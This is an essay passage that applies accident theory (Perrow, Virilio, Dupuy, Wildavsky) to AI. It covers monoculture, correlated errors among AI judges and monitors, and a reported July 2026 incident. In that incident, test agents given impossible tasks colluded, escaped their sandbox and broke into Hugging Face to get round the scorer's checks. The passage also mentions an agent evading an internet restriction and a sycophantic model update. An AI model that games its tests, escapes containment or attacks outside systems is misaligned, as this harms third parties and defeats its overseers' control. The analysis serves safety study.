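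The two outages in the previous section show how much Perrow's later argument about concentration adds to his original theory. The Amazon outage was close to a normal accident, since it grew out of an interaction that nobody expected. The CrowdStrike crash was a component failure that one more test would have caught, yet it did more harm in more countries because so many large organisations used the same product. Perrow's original theory would class the crash as preventable, but it came closer than the Amazon outage to Virilio's integral accident. Perrow's later argument explains its size.

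Concentration can be dangerous without speed, so Perrow's later position still differs from Virilio's in one important way. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, General Motors stopped work at a truck plant in Louisiana because it was short of Japanese parts. Those parts travelled by ship or plane, and the shortage took days to take effect. The plant held few spare parts, and a fuller warehouse would have kept it running without slowing anything down.

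## Correlated and fast failures of AI systems

The concentration that Perrow came to fear exists in AI too, because many businesses now depend on models from a handful of developers. If those models share a weakness, their users may all make the same mistake. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, may also act faster than people can check them. Several agents may also interact to produce a result that nobody wanted. These problems need different remedies, though people often treat them as one. For example, using a variety of models may reduce shared mistakes, but it doesn't slow any agent down.

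### When everyone uses the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

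In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

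Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own staff rank the candidates correctly 80 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 88 percent of the time. Wrong rankings are always in exactly the reverse order. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire people worth 12 in total when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 10.8. If both rely on their own staff, the average total is 10.96. The staff make more mistakes, but when one firm wrongly takes the worst candidate, the other may still recognise the best one. Neither firm gains by returning to its own staff while the other keeps the algorithm, because its own average would fall from 5.4 to 5.2.

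The loss in this example is only about 1.5 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can become in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. But some people can do very badly even when overall welfare falls little. In his essay on Virilio for Real Life, Zachary Loeb imagines someone trapped in a nightmare after an AI system refuses them a loan. A single refusal matters less if the next bank judges the applicant differently, but when every bank uses the same model, the applicant gets the same answer everywhere.

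*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. If all the firms used one model for the same job, 75 percent would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of these people were surely a poor fit, so not every exclusion was a mistake.

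Monoculture also had advantages in the same simulation. When each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because top-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose among them. With a shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of being hired, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose at random. People who had time for only a few applications were therefore at less of a disadvantage.

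Rejections like these would arrive one at a time over months, not all at once like Virilio's integral accident. A fault in a shared model could cause failures everywhere at once only if every copy received the same question at the same time, which might happen when share prices fall suddenly. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that financial firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell the same assets in a crisis.

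### Different models, similar mistakes

Using different models is the obvious remedy, but it works only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each misjudge an answer 10 percent of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. The first term covers the cases in which exactly two checkers err, and the second covers those in which all three do. If the checkers always err together, the majority is wrong 10 percent of the time, and two of the three are useless. Voting can even make things worse. If exactly two checkers share every error, the majority is wrong 15 percent of the time, more often than any of them alone.

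Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested almost exactly this arrangement by asking language models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time on 400 pairs of answers. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been wrong about 2 percent of the time. It was wrong 6.7 percent of the time, hardly better than one good judge. On a second set of 300 pairs, the three judges averaged 71 percent correct, and their majority vote was correct 68 percent of the time.

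The loss of information depends on ρ (rho), the average correlation between the judges' errors. A group of *n* judges provides roughly as much independent evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

separate ones. For the three frontier judges ρ was 0.56, so they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would help very little, since the total can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports much the same for small models making rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones.

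Two larger studies from 2025 had already suggested this. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 33 percent. In a second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

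Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so any measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that chance would produce. The basic formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

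If two models are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. If the observed figure is 91 percent, κ is the excess over chance, 0.09, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.18, which gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to include the probability a model assigns to each answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

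The researchers also found that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. The largest of three Qwen models marked 71 percent of the smallest one's answers correct and 67 percent of an unrelated Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the Llama model had scored 51 percent and the small Qwen model 41 percent, so a developer who relied on that judge would have preferred the worse model.

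Some of this similarity may come from the questions themselves, since a question can have one especially tempting wrong answer that would attract people too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by estimating from other models how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Across 38 models, they still found more shared errors than chance would produce, though the excess was modest.

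Mistakes in the answer key are another possible explanation. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same error, and such cases would make up a larger share of the best models' apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10 percent of their reference answers and found that the correlation hardly moved, but they used weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

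AI models' forecasting errors can be highly correlated without the models sharing a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. When something really surprising happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so errors of this kind would be correlated even if the models had nothing in common except good judgement.

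Human programmers also make shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised Perrow. Programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. The article also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which five AI-written versions of a program decided by majority vote. Voting improved reliability, but by less than half as much as it would have with independent versions.

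On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote sometimes rejected a correct answer.

### More than people can check

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, warns that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm. Intervening in the Flash Crash was difficult because events unfolded in milliseconds, but with AI agents the difficulty is more often the number of actions they take.

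Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each take one action a minute. If a reviewer can check one action a minute, the company would need 1,000 reviewers to check everything, so it will probably check a sample instead. Ten reviewers could check a random 1 percent of the actions. They would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful action if the agents took 300, but only a 1 percent chance if the agents took one.

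Sampling is therefore quite good at detecting harm that agents repeat, but nearly useless against a single irreversible act, such as deleting the only copy of a database. A company can require a person to approve such acts in advance, which works but gives up some of the speed that made the agents attractive.

The company could also have another AI model check every action. A model is fast enough, but how much it protects depends on the correlations described above. Suppose three checkers each miss one harmful action in ten. Only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three if their blind spots are independent, but one in ten does if their blind spots coincide. The company would see three approvals either way, so it could not tell from the approvals alone whether the blind spots coincide.

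Virilio thought people would lose control because signals travel at the speed of light. The problem here is a shortage of human attention, which enough agents would cause even if their signals travelled slowly.

### Results that nobody intended

Agents that people check carefully one by one can still cause trouble together. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's, probably because the second seller had no copy and planned to buy one from the first if anyone ordered it. Together the two rules raised both prices by about 27 percent a day, and the higher one passed $23 million before a person intervened.

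These were very simple programs, and no one bought the book, but inspecting either rule alone would not have revealed the problem. The prices took weeks to become absurd while nobody was watching, so speed contributed little to the failure.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts such dangers into three groups. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, come into conflict because they want different things, or collude in a way that harms other people. They can collude without an agreement. In simulations that Emilio Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, pricing programs that learned by trial and error came to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate.

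The Bank of England also warned in 2025 that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and start to act in ways that make them more likely. The Bank had not seen this happen. Such a model would be making money, as its owners intended, and only the market as a whole would suffer.

### From normal accidents to "Unsafe at any AUC"

Perrow's theory of normal accidents seems to fit surprises of this kind, and writers applied it to AI before agents were common. Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to normal accidents and that even cautious regulation might not prevent them all.

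*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines Perrow's theory with high-reliability theory and gives an example from the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers had begun to use adaptive controllers. These controllers adjust their own settings by observing the machine they control. While the machine runs smoothly, the controller receives little information, and its settings slowly drift until the machine begins to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller the information it needs to correct its settings, and the problem disappears, leaving the operators mystified. This failure, called "bursting", cannot happen in a thermostat, which does not learn. It is a good example of what Virilio meant by a specific accident, because it comes from the same ability to learn that makes the controller useful.

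They also warn that a system that explains an AI's failures can mislead people, as the instruments at Three Mile Island did. An AI that reports only that something has gone wrong may be easier to repair than one that gives a convincing but false reason.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) use the same history to argue instead that a high score shows that a component works well, but not that the whole system is safe. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The paper's example is an American model that selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs,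 and predicting costs more accurately would not have helped.

This is close to Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. But Kroll and colleagues also call it a misconception to blame disasters on unforeseeable interactions. In their view, the risks behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and Challenger were well known beforehand, and organisations failed to act on them. Elsewhere in the article they follow Perrow more closely, writing that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Each statement can be true of different accidents, but the remedies differ. A company that ignores warnings needs to listen to its engineers, whereas one that had no warning needs a simpler system or one with more slack.

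Kroll and colleagues also dismiss fears of AI as a disaster in itself. They reject questions about risk "from AI" because they think these distract from the people, incentives and organisations around any real system. An incident in July 2026, the month their article appeared, supports much of their argument but makes this part of it harder to accept.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, in an environment it had tried to close off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped and broke into parts of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The models were operating with reduced safeguards, and one unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

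OpenAI invited two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that the test's writers had unintentionally made impossible. While looking for another way to get a passing mark, these agents noticed traces of other agents in a service they all used.

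On the evening of 8 July one agent set up a message board there. More than 50 others joined within a few hours, and eventually about 1,200 took part. By the end of 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. One agent became a coordinator and handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the rest. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, and about 700 agents joined it.

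METR concluded that the agents broke into another company's systems mainly to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked. They had discovered within hours how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to get round that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put it into operation.

It is less clear what ended the incident. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and the message board had become much quieter by the end of the next day. Hugging Face had also revoked some credentials on its own initiative. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials and heard that this had already been done.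 None of these accounts describes anyone at OpenAI recognising the attack and halting it while it was under way.

METR's investigation has limits. A person spending a minute on each message, eight hours a day, would need almost five months to read them all, and the agents' full records were much longer. The investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also lacked a small part of the relevant data, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says the text notes any other important redactions. The main numbers are probably about right, but the account of what the agents were trying to do relies partly on AI models' interpretations of other AI models' behavior.

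Speed explains less of the incident than one might expect. The agents communicated for more than two days before they attacked Hugging Face, which was plenty of time to switch off the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier signs. Agents had used the same shared service to communicate in May, and in early July they had compromised it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an admission that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Kroll and colleagues would have predicted these failures.

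Interaction between the agents explains much more. METR found that the agents reached some goals together that none could have reached alone. OpenAI had relied on each agent being isolated, but the agents shared a service, much as a hospital's two supposedly independent generators might share a fuel tank. Many of the agents were also copies of the same few models, which probably made it easier for them to arrive at similar plans and accept one another's, although METR didn't test this.

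The impossible tasks, the reduced safeguards, the shared service and the missed warnings were all decisions or oversights by people, as Kroll and colleagues could point out, and they are what OpenAI could most easily have changed. But a faulty valve in the same environment would not have recruited 700 others, so any analysis of the incident has to include what the models did as well as what the organisation did.

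The incident was not an integral accident, because it meets only one of the criteria, a shared cause. It harmed only OpenAI, Hugging Face and a few other outside systems. It developed over days, Hugging Face could defend itself, and both companies kept running. But it shows that a large number of separate agents can become a connected system without their owner noticing, which is one of the conditions for a much larger failure.

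### Whether "accident" is the right word

It is hard to find a better phrase than the "accidental attack" in Willison's title, though it sounds contradictory. The incident was an accident for OpenAI, where nobody wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face, but the defenders at Hugging Face had to treat it as an attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue the aims their developers had set) as a failure of security.

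Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that dividing risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third kind, which they called structural. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way its developers didn't intend, and misuse happens when a person uses a system to do harm. Structural risk can arise when a technology changes people's incentives so that harm becomes more likely, even if no system malfunctions and nobody has bad intentions.

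The Hugging Face incident was an accident by these definitions, since nobody had asked for the attack. It may also have had a structural element, because developers who compete to release better models have a reason to keep testing when they might otherwise stop to investigate an odd result. It isn't clear whether this pressure affected OpenAI's response to the warnings.

The word "accident" is misleading in one respect, however, because the agents behaved more like burglars than like a ship hitting rocks or a part wearing out. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Whether or not a model can intend anything in the way a person does, these agents searched for weaknesses, tried again when they failed, and told each other what worked.

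A barrier that would be excellent against random faults can be almost worthless against many agents with the same goal. Engineers often protect a system with several imperfect barriers, assuming that a random fault is unlikely to get past all of them. But if a barrier stops 99 percent of attempts and 700 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is more than 99.9 percent. If that agent then shares its method, the barrier no longer stops any of them.

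Virilio's distinction between weapons by function and weapons by destination helps only a little here, because a person chose the use in all his examples and no person did at Hugging Face. Williams and Yampolskiy met the same difficulty when they reviewed a public database of 92 AI incidents. They found some malicious intent in eight, and in two of those the only possible malicious party was the AI itself. One of the two involved bots that kept undoing each other's edits on Wikipedia, though Williams and Yampolskiy traced the hostility to the goals people had given the bots.

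### Reasons for less alarm

Models still differ, and less similar models tend to share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou measured similarity with a program that compresses text by finding repeated patterns. If it can compress two models' answers much better together than separately, the answers share patterns that a reader may not see. The excess of shared errors over chance was about half as large for the most dissimilar pairs as for the most similar ones. The overall relationship between dissimilarity and shared errors was weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, but it was negative in all ten groups of test questions. A company could use a measure like this to choose a checker that is less likely to share its agents' blind spots.

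Adding weaker models to a panel can also improve its accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six frontier judges, the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90 to 91.5 percent. The small models were much less accurate than the frontier judges, but they made different mistakes. The three best judges alone reached 93.3 percent, so more variety does not always make up for lower quality.

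A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also replace it for everyone at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This was a clear case of monoculture, since one change affected an enormous number of conversations at once. Three days later, after complaints, OpenAI began to restore the previous version, without the visits to individual computers that technicians had to make after the CrowdStrike crash.

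The same episode shows that a staged release can miss problems. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly wrong, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. A staged release works best when the failure is obvious, such as a computer crash. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or undo what an agent has done with somebody else's data.

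Developers can also stop work. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned training run, which it started at the end of that month. On 20 September an agent in another training run got round a restriction on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

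Like the halts in share trading, these pauses count against Virilio's picture of people as helpless onlookers. A company gave up time and probably money because it was worried about an accident, even though nobody had died. But people have to start a pause by hand, so it can prevent the next incident only if somebody has noticed the last one. In July, the message board had been running for more than two days before the attack began.

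## What should follow from the thesis

Virilio's practical proposal was that science museums should put a hall of accidents beside every hall of machines. He suggested this in *Pure War* and later devoted an article to it in April 1986. He wanted the public to study how machines fail, and he didn't ask anyone to give up ships or trains.

### A museum of accidents

The new science museum at La Villette prompted Virilio's 1986 article. In the 1960s the authorities had built an enormous slaughterhouse on the site, just as refrigerated lorries were making it unnecessary, and it closed in 1974. Virilio reminded readers of this "monumental error in programming" and asked how anyone could celebrate the triumphs of reason there without also mentioning failure.

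Virilio did not want his museum of accidents to display burnt-out wreckage, which he thought would only feed visitors' morbid curiosity. He compared such displays to a beggar exaggerating his sores to arouse pity. He wanted visitors to see the failure while it is happening, in high-speed film and computer-generated images. This is a good idea, because a film showing water spilling from one compartment of the Titanic into the next would explain why the ship sank, which a piece of its hull does not.

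Virilio's closing claim, that television already was this museum, rests on an odd example, because the event he chose wasn't an accident. On 18 February 1986 the news showed a demolition planned by engineers, in which a 180-metre block of flats near Paris collapsed into 70,000 tons of rubble in eight seconds.

If television already was the museum, nobody needed to build another. Virilio had answered this objection by 2002. In his later text on the museum, he calls television a "museum of horrors" that repeats disasters until they become banal. He compares this with the Soviet media, which hid accidents by not reporting them, and considers both censorship. This contrast between East and West is too simple, because in his foreword to *Unknown Quantity* he complains that French experts had concealed Chernobyl's contamination of eastern France. But he is right that repetition teaches very little,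 since someone who watched Challenger explode fifty times would learn nothing about the rubber rings in its boosters.

### What visitors saw in Paris

Virilio was able to try the idea after 11 September 2001. According to ZKM's *Unknown Quantity*, he broke off work on a book about the integral accident to put together an exhibition. It ran from 29 November 2002 to 30 March 2003 at the Fondation Cartier, a centre for contemporary art in Paris. Virilio called it a prefiguration of the future museum. Fondation Cartier's *Unknown Quantity* gives a more modest aim, to start a discussion rather than present a history of accidents.

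The fullest description comes from a review by Sven Sterken, *Ce qui arrive*. On the ground floor, the architect Lebbeus Woods installed 900 thin aluminium rods, bent in different directions to trace how the pieces of the building would fall if it collapsed. The sculptor Nancy Rubins hung a huge mass of parts from scrapped planes. A sound installation amplified the hum of the ceiling lights, and a visitor who took a flash photograph could set off a burst of noise.

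The films were on the lower level, where visitors saw New Yorkers fleeing across the Brooklyn Bridge on 11 September and webcam images of the Manhattan skyline taken every five seconds that month. Bruce Conner's *Crossroads* showed a 1946 atomic test at Bikini from 27 viewpoints. Archive footage of Challenger, the Tenerife collision, the Amoco Cadiz oil spill and a 2001 explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse played on a loop. The centrepiece was a filmed conversation about Chernobyl between Virilio and the Belarusian writer Svetlana Alexievich, who had interviewed survivors.

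Sterken was not impressed. He was surprised that a moralist like Virilio had given in to the appetite for more pictures of the same thing, and the sirens and weeping witnesses reminded him of a funfair. The conversation about Chernobyl made sense to him only when he read it in the catalogue. He even found the old films of exploding rockets reassuring, because they suggested that distant heroes were keeping progress going. The artist Nechvatal was angrier. He lived in downtown New York and had seen the ruins of the World Trade Center every day, and in *Joseph Nechvatal on "Ce qui arrive" / "Unknown Quantity"* he called it irresponsible to put a deliberate attack in a museum of accidents.

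These are serious objections by Virilio's own standards. In 1986 he asked for explanations instead of ruins, and in 2002 for a critical distance from the horrors on television, but much of the exhibition consisted of looped disaster footage. Zapata Clavería (2018), in *Miedo y riesgo tecnológico en el catastrofismo filosófico*, defends the idea by arguing that a gallery, unlike a broadcast, gives people time to reflect. That is plausible in principle, but Sterken's visit suggests that time in a gallery isn't enough. Woods's rods came closest to the 1986 plan because they showed the course of an accident that had not happened yet, though Sterken found them unconvincing too.

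Virilio also wanted a permanent museum in Paris, but Radio Ecoshock reports that this did not happen. Japan Airlines opened something like it in Tokyo in 2006, a centre near Haneda airport where its staff can see the broken bulkhead from one of its jumbo jets and learn how it failed. The jet crashed into a mountain in August 1985, killing 520 people, because Boeing had badly repaired the bulkhead, near the tail, seven years before. The centre contains wreckage, which Virilio had wanted to avoid, but it is arguably a better museum of accidents than the Paris exhibition was, because it explains the cause to the people best placed to prevent another crash.

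Virilio later expanded his idea for the museum into one for a university in *The University of Disaster*, published in 2007 (Armitage, *2030*). In *Virilio's Latest*, Ebert (2010) describes the book as a study of the planet and the humanities, both under siege from a "Big Science" that is colonising the human body and has ambitions to colonise space. Scholars at the university would study the disasters that come with scientific success. Nobody founded it, but accident investigators, safety engineers and sociologists such as Perrow already did much of the work that Virilio wanted it to do.

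### Whether Virilio was a Luddite

Virilio responded to accidents by proposing a museum of them, which doesn't obviously make him an enemy of technology. He told Der Derian that his call for atheism was "not simply anti-technology" and that he was an amateur of technology, a word that in French also means a lover of something. His other image, Jacob wrestling with the angel, suits him better, because he said that people must obey as well as resist, and an atheist would have no reason to obey. Obajtek-Kirkwood (2005), reviewing two of his books, also concludes that he doesn't criticise technology as such, because he grants that planes cross the Atlantic in six hours as well as crash.

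In *Virilio, War, and Technology*, Kellner quotes Virilio's remark that "totalitarianism is latent in technology" and calls his writing on computers "shrilly technophobic". Virilio defended himself by saying that somebody had to balance all the praise for technology. Kellner agrees that most of the praise was uncritical, but he thinks a theory of technology should describe its benefits as well as its harms.

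Kellner's more important charge is political. He sees technology as contested, with governments and companies trying to control it while other people try to use it for their own purposes. The internet, for example, could give a voice to groups that the big broadcasters had shut out. Virilio leaves no room for such struggles, so his criticism becomes a lament. Kellner credits him with wanting political control of technology, but Virilio never explains who should exercise it or how.

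One of Virilio's own examples, the tape of the police beating Rodney King, supports Kellner. Without it the officers would probably never have faced a jury. Virilio was so interested in the speed of the news that he overlooked how an ordinary person had used a cheap video camera to hold the police to account.

Kellner was probably too hopeful. Around the end of the 1990s he expected a softer "Microsoft capitalism" with less lethal and more decentralised technologies, though he also warned of near-monopolies. A handful of companies now run much of the internet, and the police use cameras as readily as protesters do. These developments are consistent with his view that technology is contested, since one side can lose, but they make Virilio's gloom look less eccentric.

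The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Most objected to particular machines that employers were using to cut wages and make poor cloth, and they often left other machines alone. Virilio wasn't a Luddite in that sense, because he wanted nothing destroyed, or in the popular sense, because he didn't reject new technology altogether. But the Luddites knew which machines they opposed and what they wanted from the owners, while Virilio could rarely have said which technologies to accept or on what terms.

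### Fear as a guide and as a means of rule

Hans Jonas, another philosopher who expected technology to bring catastrophe, did offer a rule. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life on earth. Nobody can foresee all those effects, so Jonas added a "heuristics of fear", by which people should give more weight to a forecast of danger to human survival than to a forecast of great gains. This fear has to be deliberate, because hardly anyone naturally fears a harm that may affect strangers in two hundred years.

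The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy went further in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an enlightened catastrophism"), published in 2002, the year the Paris exhibition opened. Salomon discussed both in the same article. Zapata Clavería presents Dupuy's argument in four steps.

1. Experts treat a possible catastrophe as a risk, with a probability, as if it were a game of chance.
2. An event that has never happened has no observed frequency, so the probability is only the experts' guess.
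3. As long as people think a catastrophe is merely possible, they don't believe in it strongly enough to act.
4. So they should act as if it were certain, and look back at the present from a time after it has happened.

Greenpeace did something similar in 2009, with posters in which aged world leaders apologised, supposedly in 2020, for not having stopped climate change.

The fourth step seems to defeat itself, since a catastrophe that people can prevent is not certain. Dupuy answers that a prophet of doom speaks in order to be proved wrong. The certainty is then a useful fiction, but people who know it is a fiction may not act on it. Zapata Clavería adds that if experts are wrong to reduce uncertainty to a number, Dupuy is no more justified in treating it as fate. Concentrating on one catastrophe can also distract people from more likely ones. If a philosopher already knows what will happen,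 citizens have little left to decide.

Virilio distrusted fear because he thought it served those in power. In *The Administration of Fear* he argues that constant pictures of disaster keep the public in a panic that governments can use, and that frightened people ask for more technology to protect them. In his example, which Zapata Clavería reports, footage of the burning Twin Towers, shown over and over, helped win support for the invasion of Iraq. It may well have done so in the United States, but on 15 February 2003 millions of people around the world, nearly all of whom must have seen the same footage, marched against the invasion.

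There is better evidence that pictures of disaster mislead people. As Zapata Clavería points out, psychologists have found that people overestimate dangers they can easily call to mind. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, roughly half the number killed in the attacks.

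Jonas could reply that he wanted people to fear disasters that have never happened, which television cannot show. But governments can exploit that fear as well. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the American national security adviser, warned against waiting for a mushroom cloud to prove that Iraq had nuclear weapons. Her argument closely resembled Jonas's heuristics of fear, but Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had ended years before. Fear can help people decide which dangers to investigate, but they need evidence before they act.

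### Giving up a technology, or learning by mistakes

Virilio wanted people to slow down. Even a short pause can be useful. In 1974 biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms suspended some of their experiments, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming them. AI developers paused for a similar purpose in 2026, though they had already had incidents of their own. Perrow went further and recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting shipping and DNA research, and tolerating and improving systems such as airlines and chemical plants. His advice is easier to use than a general call for slowness because it distinguishes between technologies by how much harm they could do and what it would cost to replace them.

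The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that restraint isn't automatically safe. He compared anticipation, which tries to prevent dangers before they appear, with resilience, the ability to recover from them and learn. He accepted anticipation for well-understood dangers, but argued that most dangers are surprises, so a society usually does better if it tries things, discovers its mistakes, and has enough wealth and knowledge to correct them. A rule against trying anything until somebody proves it harmless also stops people from discovering how to make it safer.

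Wildavsky also insisted that forgoing a technology has victims. One example is smallpox inoculation, in which doctors infected healthy people with material from a patient's sores to give them a milder form of the disease. During the Boston epidemic of 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people, of whom six (2.5 percent) died. Of the roughly 5,900 people who caught smallpox in the ordinary way, 844 (about 14 percent) died. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of inoculation, because some of Boylston's patients might never have caught smallpox otherwise, and inoculated patients could infect others. Even so, a ban would probably have killed more people than it saved, though nobody could have identified its victims the way opponents could identify the six patients who died.

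Abandoning nuclear power can kill people too. After Fukushima, Germany closed many of its reactors earlier than planned and burned more coal in their place. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year.

Dupuy and Wildavsky both start from the premise that nobody can reliably predict the worst accidents, but they draw opposite conclusions. They disagree because Wildavsky assumes that most people will survive a mistake and can correct it, whereas Dupuy is thinking of mistakes that cannot be corrected afterwards.

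Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose a technology would save 1,000 lives a year for 50 years. If its one serious accident killed 5,000 people, and engineers then removed the cause, the technology would still save 45,000 lives on balance, and forgoing it would be a terrible mistake. Now suppose the accident would kill all eight billion people on earth. The technology would then save more lives than it took, on average, only if the chance of the accident over the 50 years were below 50,000 in eight billion, or 1 in 160,000.

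Nobody can tell a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance when the event has never happened, so Dupuy's complaint about invented probabilities is most convincing where the stakes are highest. But opponents of any invention could claim that it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, so they should at least have to explain how it would do so.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to give such explanations in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, but they cannot put back a ball they have drawn. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities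 that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they become much better at preventing crime and at cooperating across the world. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population.

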